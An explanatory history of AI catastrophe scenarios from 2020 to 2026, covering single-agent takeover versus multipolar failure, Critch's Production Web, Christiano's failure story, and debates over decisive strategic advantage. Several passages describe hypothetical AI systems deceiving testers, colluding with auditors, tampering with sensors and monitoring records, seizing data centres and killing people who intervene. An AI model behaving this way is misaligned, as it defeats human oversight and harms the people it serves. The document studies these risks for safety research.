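# How AI catastrophe without a single takeover gained attention: multipolar failure and gradual disempowerment, 2020–2026

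## Two kinds of AI catastrophe story, and where the debate stood in 2020

Writers on existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) have told two kinds of story about how AI could cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future away from people. In a single-agent takeover, one AI system with harmful goals, or many copies of it acting together, seizes control from humanity. In a multipolar failure, many AI systems, firms and states interact in ways that cause people to lose control or die, and no single system, firm or state is the main cause.

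The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" come partly from international relations, where a unipolar world has one dominant power and a multipolar world has several of comparable strength. An AI takeover produces a unipolar world in which the AI is the dominant power. For most of the 2010s the takeover story was the more familiar one, though the book that contains its best-known version also has a chapter on multipolar outcomes.

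### Why Bostrom expected one winner

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) starts from the question of speed. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, used "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond the combined ability of humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He wrote the speed as a ratio:

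Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so when it is high, a lot of effort produces little progress. Nobody has units for either quantity, and Bostrom called the formula merely qualitative, but it explains why he expected a fast takeoff. He thought recalcitrance would probably be low near the human level, since developers could add hardware and let the system absorb the contents of the internet. He also described a "crossover", the point after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. From then on, optimization power grows with the system's intelligence. He concluded that a takeoff would probably be explosive, though he could not rule out a slow one. For instance, the first human-level system might need supercomputers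 that are too expensive to scale up.

The speed of a takeoff determines how many projects go through it together. Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile, and found that the leading country was between about one month and about sixty months ahead of its nearest rival. Gaps of that size are longer than a fast takeoff, so the first project would finish before the second had begun. They are shorter than a slow takeoff, so several projects would go through it at the same time.

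The moderate case could go either way. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and it leads its rival by six months. The two takeoffs overlap, but the leader reaches superintelligence at month twelve and the rival reaches its own crossover only at month fifteen. For those three months, the leader is vastly stronger than anyone else.

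Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that an actor has a level of technology and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination." An actor may have such an advantage and not use it. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom listed reasons why human organisations hold back, including the cost of war, moral rules, uncertainty about the result, and the fear that fellow conspirators will stage a second coup. He argued that these reasons would weigh less with an AI, because a single unified agent has no fellow conspirators and may have goals that it can always pursue further. An AI with a decisive advantage would therefore be more likely than a human organisation to form what he called a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

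Much of this depends on a fast takeoff, and some readers who accepted the logic doubted that premise. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of them. In a comment on Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a post in Katja Grace's online reading group on the book, he agreed that very fast changes in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if they came as a surprise. Without such changes, he wrote, "I don't see much reason to think of AI as exceptional." The debate over how large a lead any developer could build was still going on in 2026.

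Bostrom gave the other possibility, in which several powers come through the transition and none can dominate, one chapter out of fifteen. Chapter 11 mainly compares human workers to horses, which worked alongside carriages and ploughs until cars and tractors replaced them. Digital workers are cheap to copy, so their numbers could grow until wages fell below what a human needs to live on, and people without capital or welfare payments would be in trouble. Bostrom also asks whether minds shaped by that much competition would still enjoy anything, or even be conscious. The chapter contains most of the elements of the economic stories that appeared seven years later. But Bostrom thought a multipolar world might not last, because a second technological jump could give one power a decisive advantage, or the powers could merge by treaty.

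### The takeover story in steps

The takeover story requires a misaligned machine, one whose goals are wrong. Alignment is the degree to which a system does what the people it serves want. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudges a stock is incompetent, but its goal is fine. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to one giving a bad presentation.

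In this story, developers train a capable system that ends up with goals somewhat different from the ones they intended. They cannot see this, because they have no reliable way to identify a system's goals by examining its internals. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on and has more computing power and money. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, and it is why the catastrophe does not depend on the machine hating anyone.

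A weak system that openly defied its developers would be corrected or shut down, so a system able to work this out has a reason to cooperate. It performs well in tests, and its developers give it more to do. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for what happens when such a system becomes strong enough to stop cooperating. Carlsmith argued that a system with long-term goals gains influence by being deployed, so it has an incentive to show the good behaviour that testers are looking for. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of safety than developers would like.

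Next the system gets ahead, which in Bostrom's version happens through a fast or moderate takeoff, partly because the system improves itself. Finally, it seizes control. Bostrom described the skills this would take, such as hacking into computers for more processing power and persuading people, or whole states, to act on the system's behalf. By the time anyone understands what has happened, nobody is strong enough to reverse it.

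Carlsmith's report is the careful statement of this line of thought. It appeared in April 2021 but sets out an argument that had been around for years, as six claims about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for them.
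2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking adds up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
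6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each step a rough probability and arrived at about 5 per cent for the whole chain. In May 2022 he raised the figure to more than 10 per cent. He called the estimate subjective and highly unstable, so it is mainly useful for identifying which step a reader disagrees with.

None of the premises requires a single agent. The fourth counts damage done collectively, and the fifth concerns power-seeking "in aggregate". Carlsmith wrote that misbehaviour by many uncoordinated systems could add up to catastrophe even if no single system or deployment decision caused it. He also separated five ideas that earlier writers tended to bundle together: a fast takeoff, a break with past trends, a concentration of capability in one actor, explosive growth in capability driven by feedback, and a system that repeatedly improves itself. He assumed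 none of them, though each can affect the danger.

He did keep misaligned power-seeking, and here his report differs from the other family of stories. He reasoned that a system that causes harm without seeking power will not resist when people try to stop it, so they should be able to notice the problem and correct it in time. In a multipolar failure, that expectation turns out wrong. People see the harm and the systems do not resist, but people still do not correct the problem because too much depends on carrying on.

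### Ancestors of the multipolar story

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander had described such a case in his 2016 essay *Ascended Economy?*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined a battery company that replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with software and robots because each replacement raises profit. An algorithmic fund then buys the company, and its customers become other automated firms. If this happened everywhere, the economy would keep growing but serve no human purpose. In his smallest example, a steel company trades steel for a robot company's mining robots, and the two could keep trading forever.

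Alexander was not sure that his story worked. The first companies exist to sell things to people, so a closed loop would have to form by accident, or through slight shifts in purpose across very many layers of firms. He also did not expect it to happen, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory long before anyone had automated a whole economy, a scenario closer to Bostrom's.

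Christiano's "What failure looks like", posted in March 2019, has two halves, and the first also has no villain. Machine learning is good at pursuing what people can measure. A police force can train a system to reduce reported crime, but training one to make people safe is much harder. As the systems get stronger, they improve the measured figures while what people cared about is lost, and the institutions that might correct this also rely on the figures. Human judgement gradually has less influence over where society is going.

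The second half is closer to a takeover, but by many systems rather than one. Training may happen to produce systems that seek influence, because such systems can pass their tests and spread by behaving well. They end up running much of the economy. Then a war or some other shock makes a few of them fail, those failures set off others, and people cannot regain control. This is an early description of correlated failure, in which many systems go wrong in the same way at the same time. Carlsmith cited this half as an example of catastrophe from uncoordinated systems.

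Also in 2019, AI governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe approached the question from security policy. People usually sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse, both of which trace harm to a person or machine that did the wrong thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, in which the technology changes the incentives of people who are all behaving sensibly. For example, if AI makes it easier to find an enemy's hidden missiles, each nuclear state has more reason to fear a first strike and to act early in a crisis, without any malfunction or malice.

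In 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger published ARCHES (AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety), a research agenda that sorts problems by whether one or many human stakeholders hand work to one or many AI systems. A method for making one system obey one person addresses the simplest of these four cases, but it leaves open what happens when many parties, each with its own obedient system, compete or bargain with one another. Critch argued that this many-to-many case deserved the most attention. Carlsmith disagreed, writing that he would feel substantially better about the situation if someone solved the one-to-one case. Much of the later debate over gradual disempowerment repeats this disagreement.

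When a survey in August 2020 asked researchers to compare several catastrophe scenarios, the multipolar ideas were scattered across a personal blog, a web forum, a policy magazine and a technical agenda. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, brought several of them together as forerunners of his own story about automated companies. He also included a small grid of the number of powers against the speed of takeoff, to make the point that a multipolar failure can be slow or fast. The stories also differ in whether anyone intends the outcome.

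| Story | How many agents? | How fast? | Does anyone intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's takeover | One AI system, or its copies | Minutes to a few years | Yes, the AI system |
| Carlsmith's power-seeking systems | One or many | Any speed | Each system seeks power, but nobody need plan the total |
| Alexander's ascended economy | Many automated firms | Years to centuries | No |
| Christiano, first half | Many systems and institutions | Gradual | No |
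| Christiano, second half | Many AI systems | Gradual, then a sudden collapse | Systems seek influence, without needing a common plan |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk | Many states and firms | Any speed | No |

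## 2021: stories of catastrophe with no single culprit

In the spring of 2021, the AI safety researchers Critch and Christiano each published a story in which people lose control of an automated economy and no single machine or company is to blame. Critch posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on the web forum LessWrong on 31 March. Christiano had written *Another (outer) alignment failure story* a few months earlier, and he published it on 7 April after Critch's post reminded him to. The stories describe similar worlds, but Critch blamed competition for the ending, while Christiano blamed machines that people had trained on the wrong goal. They argued about this at length in the comments under Critch's post, where the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and several others joined in.

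### Processes that do not depend on who carries them out

Critch wrote that AI researchers who worry about human extinction should pay more attention to processes that tend to reach the same outcome regardless of which agents carry out the steps. He called these robust agent-agnostic processes, or RAAPs, and gave the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant.

The walk is robust because small disturbances do not stop it. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. The walk is also agent-agnostic because people can swap roles. Whoever is in front chooses the route and the rest follow, but different people may lead at different times, and the group still reaches the restaurant.

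Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade that friend to leave the group. Critch thought the same might be true of AI. Correcting or shutting down one system or company might not stop a dangerous process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them operate. He therefore saw RAAPs as a problem for mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested participants to a good result.

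Such a process can also be useful. Critch endorsed Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition to supply AI regulation, which he read as an attempt to set up a RAAP that would protect society. An example of a harmful RAAP is a race among AI companies to lower their safety standards, in which any company that keeps its standards falls behind.

Critch also complained that the researchers who thought in technical terms about extinction and those who thought in technical terms about such processes were almost entirely different people. The second group was large and growing, because many computer scientists train AI agents together and watch their collective behavior. He could point to only a few projects that connected the two groups, such as Dafoe's work on cooperative AI with researchers from DeepMind.

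### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies use it to build management assistants. These programs study a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software direct their staff, and it settles some conflicts between them. The software spreads through nearly every industry because companies without it fall behind. Some companies replace their chief executives with it.

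The most automated companies answer faster and negotiate better than the rest, so they begin to trade with one another. A small economy forms among companies in materials, property, construction and utilities. They are joined by a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, electricity and a place to build. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from companies outside it. One of its members develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

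At this stage people are doing well, because the companies sell them many goods at very low prices. But each company now pursues something like maximum production in its industry. Its actual objective is buried in a large network of parameters that developers tuned early on to find profitable business practices. The companies switch from banks, which are too slow for them, to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail that would have shown what the companies are doing. Board members cannot tell whether their own companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Nobody can win an antitrust lawsuit either, because the legal test is whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting cheap goods.

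Eventually everyone realises that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are well defended, and people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies no longer have any reason to please people, so less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They use up or destroy things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

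Critch then retold the story, which he labelled 1a, with some details changed. In version 1b, engineers automate their own jobs before managers do, and the coding software later produces the management software. In version 1c, some banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand regular reports on how the companies' spending will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either loosen their rules too or become less important. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, and the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

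All three versions end the same way because in each, the pressure to produce more, faster and cheaper rewards automation wherever it starts. The ending doesn't depend on whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, or on how banks and governments fall behind the companies, as long as they eventually do.

Rearranging the steps of the story illustrates a RAAP well, but it is a weak test of whether one exists. Each version assumes that the more automated company wins and that regulators everywhere eventually fail, so it cannot show what would happen if either assumption were false, for instance if a large country kept strict rules and stayed rich. A later reviewer who admired the post was unconvinced by the first assumption, since large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automated ones. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could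 deal with most of these objections.

### Competitive pressure as a control loop

Critch reasoned that if a process keeps returning to its course, a control loop probably keeps it there. A thermostat is a simple control loop that turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so the room returns to the same temperature whatever disturbs it.

In Critch's Production Web story, a company that keeps its human managers loses contracts to faster companies. It then either automates or loses more contracts and shrinks, and in both cases automated companies do a larger share of the work. Critch therefore thought one could predict that machines would replace people without predicting which company would do it or when. He also saw this competitive loop as the place to intervene, because weakening it would affect every version of the story.

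Someone looking back on such an extinction could explain it by listing the agents involved, many companies and AI systems that each played a significant part but not the main one. The same person could also say that competition to produce more had gradually excluded people from running the world and then from living in it. Critch compared these explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body in different ways without contradicting each other.

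Focusing on the agents and focusing on the process suggest different remedies. The first is to make sure that all the agents have strong preferences against marginalising or killing humans. The second is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch thought both remedies were valuable and arguably necessary. He admitted that more work was needed to define a tolerable level of pressure for any given industry, and to establish what companies would have to see before they accepted a new arrangement as more cooperative.

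### The flash war and the fast economy

Critch also wrote stories that take place quickly, partly because machines make more of the decisions in them and computer scientists might find them easier to specify in technical terms. In the flash war, two countries hope to deter attacks by each building an AI system that monitors the other's weapons and retaliates with total destruction if it detects an attack. One day a system malfunctions and the war kills everyone. In a second version, each country has people watching the system's output, under public orders to retaliate. A malfunction gives one team false information, and the result is the same.

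Adding people changes who starts the war, but both countries still answer a huge threat with another, and Critch considered this pattern the RAAP. He accepted that one could also call the war an accident, and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But a false alarm can kill everyone only if the two countries have already promised to destroy each other.

The fast economic story, version 1d, replaces companies with decentralised autonomous organisations, which are programs that make contracts and earn money in a digital currency. A fictional firm releases free software for building them, and there are five by day 30 and dozens by day 60. They arrange deals between human businesses and take a cut, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. They improve their reputation through anonymous news sites. They also give away houses, reaching 100,000 a day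 after a year. In the second year, three of them start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, and they divide the planet between them to avoid a conflict.

This version is closer to a takeover than the slow ones. The organisations hide who runs their news sites and use armed drones to pressure some national leaders to give up their nuclear weapons. No single organisation is in charge, but several deceive and threaten people, so it is harder to blame the result on competition alone.

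### Christiano's story: machines trained to make things look good

Alignment researchers often divide their problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that developers train a system on the goal they really want. Inner alignment means that the trained system pursues that goal, rather than another that happened to give good results in training. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, inner alignment turns out to be a surprisingly small problem. People lose control even though the systems keep trying to do roughly what they were trained to do.

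The story starts with an economic boom. AI systems run factories, warehouses and construction sites, advise investors, design better AI systems, and help the US defence department to choose and deploy its drones. At first people understand what is going on, but then things become too complicated for anyone to say why one factory or robot design is better than another, so people judge by results. They see Amazon pay its shareholders, American cities stay safe in war games, and their own investment balances rise.

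Some of the results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt its communications so that everything appears fine. Each failure has a sensible fix. Developers penalise a system heavily if its fraud comes to light later, audit the auditors, and check on the city by satellite as well as by radio.

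These fixes work, and the systems learn to make sure nothing looks suspicious next year as well as today. But the training signal still depends on what people can observe, and as the world gets more complicated, machines build and run most of the equipment people use to observe it. Some watchdog systems can explain real dangers for a while. But a system trained to find frightening stories will always find one, and after enough false alarms nobody listens.

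In the end the monitoring fails, and no report shows it. Machines tamper with the sensors, seize the data centres, and stop or kill the people who try to intervene. They replace the records with images of good news, so the outcome is perfect by the standard people trained them on.

Competition is present throughout Christiano's story. For a long time people understand that they could shut the new factories down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Americans also prefer safety rules that do not make their country less competitive. Competition plays a different role here than in Critch's account. It prevents people from stopping, but the danger itself comes from the machines' training. When a commenter asked whether the fault lay in the individual machines or in all of them together, Christiano answered that every machine in the story was misaligned, rather than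 each trying to help people and getting in the others' way.

Christiano did not present this story as his forecast. He had made alignment somewhat harder than he expected, society more competent, and the outcome worse, and he put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those measures. He thought a real society would probably do worse earlier, with AI systems committing fraud everywhere and the means of correcting it collapsing. The story runs over about three years, which felt a bit fast to him, and he thought it would be much less frightening over a longer period because people would have time to solve the problems.

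### Why would an obedient company stop serving its owners?

Kosoy objected that the failures in the Production Web looked like ordinary misalignment. The management assistants do not do what their owners want, so solving that problem for one system would also have prevented the catastrophe. She could see why a world with many AI systems might need research of its own. Systems that obey different people could get into a tragedy of the commons, in which each acts sensibly for its own side and everyone is worse off. Safe systems might also have to compete with unsafe ones already in use, so they would need to perform nearly as well. But she saw neither problem in Critch's description.

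Critch asked how she could tell, since the story's bad ending does not prove that any one system disobeyed its owner. He invited her to point to a particular decision that showed disobedience.

Christiano agreed with Kosoy and asked what an obedient system would decide. An automated chief executive that really was trying to benefit the shareholders would still automate the company, join the trade network and produce as efficiently as its rivals, but he asked at what point it would use its resources against its owners. Competition might force companies to invest heavily, he argued, but it would not determine what the owners did with the proceeds. If the executive saw a disaster coming, it could explain this to the board and look for a way out with the other companies, which would also lose. In the last stage of the scenario, the machines can still get electricity and build factories, and Christiano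 would expect obedient machines to put the same effort into food and oxygen.

Another commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now. Companies try to raise the value of their shares, but a shareholder may also breathe the company's pollution or own stock in a rival it destroys. This gives some support to Critch, since boards might give an automated executive the same narrow goal their companies already have.

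Critch's own answer was more specific. He suggested that the automated executive at first checks in regularly with its board, whose comments keep it close to what the board wants. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to make more decisions on its own. The executive may warn that these decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle. Each step moves the company a little further from human interests, even though the executive is following instructions.

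Christiano thought this executive was a central example of misalignment. It keeps the board happy from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants. It takes actions that it knows will lead to its owners' deaths, and only constant supervision would make it stop. He expected exactly this behaviour from existing machine-learning methods if nobody made progress on alignment. An obedient executive would use the company's resources as the owners wished whenever they asked, however quickly it acted between requests.

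Part of this disagreement is about words. Both men thought the executive's conduct was dangerous, and Critch was willing to call the companies misaligned if Christiano preferred. They still disagreed about how much supervision a well-trained system needs, which another participant suggested could be the crux. If a small team can correct the executive in a couple of days, then it was only slightly wrong to begin with, and the problem is that competing companies can't spare even two days. If each check-in takes as much human effort as a large part of the original training, the training was bad, and Christiano is right about what to fix.

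### What 0.9999 to the millionth power assumes

In the same exchange, Critch objected to Christiano's use of "aligned" as if a system either is or is not. He treated alignment as a matter of degree, and warned that it was unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is very different from 1.

The result is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero. Critch did not say what the million factors stand for. The most natural reading is a million decisions or systems, each with a 99.99 per cent chance of causing no disaster. On that reading, the expected number of disasters is about a hundred, and the result is the chance that there are none.

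Multiplying the chances assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that a failure in one system doesn't make failures in the others more or less likely. If the million systems were instead copies of one model with the same possible flaw, they would all work or all fail. There would then be a 99.99 per cent chance that none failed and a 0.01 per cent chance that all of them failed at once. Real systems would be somewhere between these extremes.

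The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. If people catch and reverse a share *c* of the failures before they do lasting harm, the chance of getting through all million decisions becomes

(1 − 0.0001 × (1 − *c*))^1,000,000

and this depends heavily on *c*:

| Share of failures that people correct | Chance that no uncorrected failure occurs |
|---|---|
| None | About 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
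| 90 per cent | About 0.005 per cent |
| 99 per cent | About 37 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | About 90 per cent |

The number could also mean that each time a company hands a decision to a machine, it keeps 99.99 per cent of its remaining alignment, which would fit the story of the boards better. After a million such steps, almost none would be left. But if the board restored the company's alignment after every thousand steps, it would never fall below about 90 per cent.

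Critch recognized that his calculation could fail because systems already close to what people want might correct themselves and get closer still. He doubted that this would happen for more than a narrow range of systems, or that anyone could say which systems were in that range without knowing how other parties would bargain. The calculation is a fair warning about small errors that nobody repairs, but it cannot show that nobody will repair them.

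### Does caring about people cost too much?

Boards drop the check-ins only if keeping them is expensive, and Christiano disagreed with Critch about the size of this effect. He thought keeping people safe and comfortable would take a small part of a fast-growing economy, so owners who paid for it would lose ground to ruthless rivals very slowly. In his view, the pressure Critch described was too weak to matter unless alignment itself turned out to be hard.

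Critch agreed that the long-run cost was tiny but worried about the early period. In his example, two competing cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture grows up that cares only about efficient business and power. It makes A more productive, but the change is subtle enough that the leaders of A and B never meet to agree on limits. By the time A begins to threaten B, A's leaders can no longer control the subculture, and B allows a similar one to grow. The machines do what the subculture's members want, and those people do not care whether humanity survives.

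Christiano asked why the subculture would win, when people who care about human welfare can also invest their money to gain influence. Critch answered that the easiest way to invest in influence would often be to copy the subculture or buy into it. He also borrowed an idea from Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups may coordinate better when their members all want the same thing. Power is a simpler goal to share than human values, which are complicated.

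Christiano did not think this worked for the Production Web, where companies succeed by beating one another. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese manufacturers would lose business, and so would one that shared its infrastructure for free. He asked Critch for a concrete example of such cooperation. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. He suspected that the parts of a company that are best at such deals would also care least about people. He then proposed to write a new post about the confusions in the thread, and the question stayed open. On the evidence in the thread, Christiano made the stronger argument here, because Critch never showed how rival companies would cooperate against their owners when the owners could not cooperate with each other.

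### Could obedient AI design the cooperation?

Kosoy gave the fullest summary of Critch's argument for research on cooperation. Any method of making an AI system safe reduces its performance somewhat. If the systems are bad at cooperating, competition pushes them all to give up safety for performance. If they are good at cooperating, they can make deals to stay safe. These deals would also make cooperative systems more profitable, so companies would choose them once researchers knew how to build them.

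She thought the argument had merit but saw a way around it. If researchers can make one AI system obey one person, that person can ask the system to design cooperative successors. Systems that are bad at cooperating would also have a reason to change themselves if they saw even a small chance that the others would too. She found it plausible that solving alignment would lead to cooperation, but she wanted more research before relying on it. Another commenter raised the same point about the boards, asking why, if many automated executives can foresee the disaster, none of them proposes an agreement to the other companies.

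In Critch's version, the executive does warn its board, and the board overrules it. Even if an AI system drafted an excellent agreement, the boards would still have to make one another keep it. Kosoy's suggestion therefore requires somebody who can enforce a deal before the companies become too strong to control.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, argued that governments could do this. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan accounted for more than 40 trillion dollars of a world economy of over 130 trillion, and China for more than 14 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Honest AI advisers would tell leaders that the current path would kill everyone, including the leaders themselves, and there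 are few enough major powers for them to strike a bargain. Shulman added that this could change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before anyone stopped them.

Critch responded that he saw at least a 10 per cent chance that, during this century, two or more cultures would each gradually give up control over their technology until humans died out without having chosen to. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 per cent at most. He said both figures were well down from three years earlier because computer scientists had begun to discuss the harms of their work and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. He offered no calculation for these estimates. Shulman answered that competition would be dangerous mainly because it led people to release badly aligned systems, so reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk.

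Another commenter proposed a flash war scenario that did not depend on disobedient AI. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that are loyal but not very good at strategy. The systems commit themselves to instant retaliation and sincerely advise their leaders that this is safe, and then an incident sets off the war. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to systems that could not forecast the result. The commenter replied that leaders might see the systems outperform people at many other tasks and assume they were good at strategy too. This is probably the thread's best example of a catastrophe with obedient AI systems, although it requires them to be bad at strategy.

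### Where the argument left new researchers

Rohin Shah, who summarised alignment research in a newsletter, thought that the two stories described much the same disaster and that each required both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination. If people fixed either, the disaster would no longer seem very plausible. Critch agreed, but he and Shah still disputed which failure a new researcher should work on.

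Critch argued that technology companies would pay for a great deal of alignment work anyway, because they want their products to follow instructions. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment in 2021, and that building a research field takes years. Customers might also be content with a system that only appeared to do a good job, leaving companies little reason to go further. Shah leaned towards alignment for technical researchers, but thought the choice mattered less than which topic a person found interesting.

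Critch expected researchers concerned with extinction to keep neglecting the problem of many parties with many AI systems for at least another three to five years. Readers were still divided when they later reviewed his post. One considered it among the most important ever written about AI catastrophe and had made everyone they mentored study it. Another thought it was well written but a distraction from the bigger problem of AI systems with goals of their own.

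## Doubts that one AI system would gain a decisive lead, 2019 to 2026

Critch's figure of 3 per cent for a takeover by a single power is plausible only if nobody is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Bostrom thought somebody probably would, because he expected a fast takeoff. From 2019, researchers argued over whether a slow takeoff could also give one project such an advantage. By 2026, several years of test results from competing companies also gave some idea of how close together those companies were.

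### What a decisive lead requires

A developer needs more than the best AI system to gain a decisive lead. Its system has to be much more capable than its rivals'. The developer, or the system acting on its own, then has to turn that capability into power over other people, for example by building weapons, breaking into computers or gaining influence over a government. It has to do this before its rivals can copy the technology or respond in another way, such as by attacking its data centres.

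A modest lead in capability could be enough if the leader can turn it into power within days and nobody notices. But even a very large lead could be useless if turning it into power takes years and rivals catch up in the meantime.

According to the wiki notes *Soft-hard takeoff*, Christiano doubted that one system would gain a decisive lead mainly because, roughly, the runners-up would have AI almost as capable as the leader's and so could fight back fairly effectively.

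### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

Christiano expected the arrival of advanced AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. People often concluded from this that no project could dominate, since it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's premise but argued that the conclusion did not follow.

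Kokotajlo compared war to chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. His evidence was mostly about equipment, such as the iron-hulled steamships that made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a thirty-year lead would be between about four months and three years. Kokotajlo, who said he was no historian, thought a lead of that length would probably be decisive.

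The comparison is between fleets and armies that were already built. A project ahead in AI research would still have to build something equivalent, and Kokotajlo assumes in his scaling that building speeds up as much as research does.

He then explained how a project could get so far ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Each project can publish a discovery or keep it secret. Everyone can use the published discoveries, so the project with the most secret ones has the most ideas to work with. Those secrets also help it make further discoveries.

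The leader would have to keep its secrets for years, and Kokotajlo thought it could. He expected spying and leaking to speed up less than the technology, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. He was not very worried about money either, since DeepMind's parent company kept funding it despite losses of something like a billion dollars a year.

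In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the transition. The front-runner is a year ahead, but spying and sales reduce this to six months. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. His own conversion rate gives 5 to 50 years, so the lead reaches his thirty-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster than it was then.

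He also considered whether the other projects could unite and shut the leader out. He thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depended more on a few talented people talking to one another, and that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. He put the chance that a single project or AI system would be able to take over at 30 per cent or more, even in Christiano's kind of future, though he was not very confident.

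### The objections, and a retraction

Christiano's main objection was that a project that refused to sell access to its inventions would end up with fewer than its competitors, which could spend their revenue on developing more. Wei Dai added that in an economy growing as fast as Christiano expected, even Google could hardly afford to invest on the necessary scale without making money in the short term. Kokotajlo accepted much of this, saying that investors rich enough to support a secret project one year would be poor compared with its competitors' backers the next.

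But Wei Dai also pointed out that a company can sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Companies with closed models do the same. Their customers use the model through an interface that the developer controls and never get the trained parameters.

Christiano also doubted that a few brilliant people would matter as much as computing power. He argued that a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and would by then be more like a coalition of states than a company.

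Kokotajlo later found a more serious problem himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, posted around January 2021, he explained that he had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas the leader has and the rival lacks, and the time the rival needs to get them. A rival that is 100 ideas behind and gains ten a month is ten months behind. If progress everywhere speeds up and the rival now gains 100 a month, the same gap of 100 ideas puts it only one month behind.

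He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As the cars accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If the leading project gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the delay becomes much shorter.

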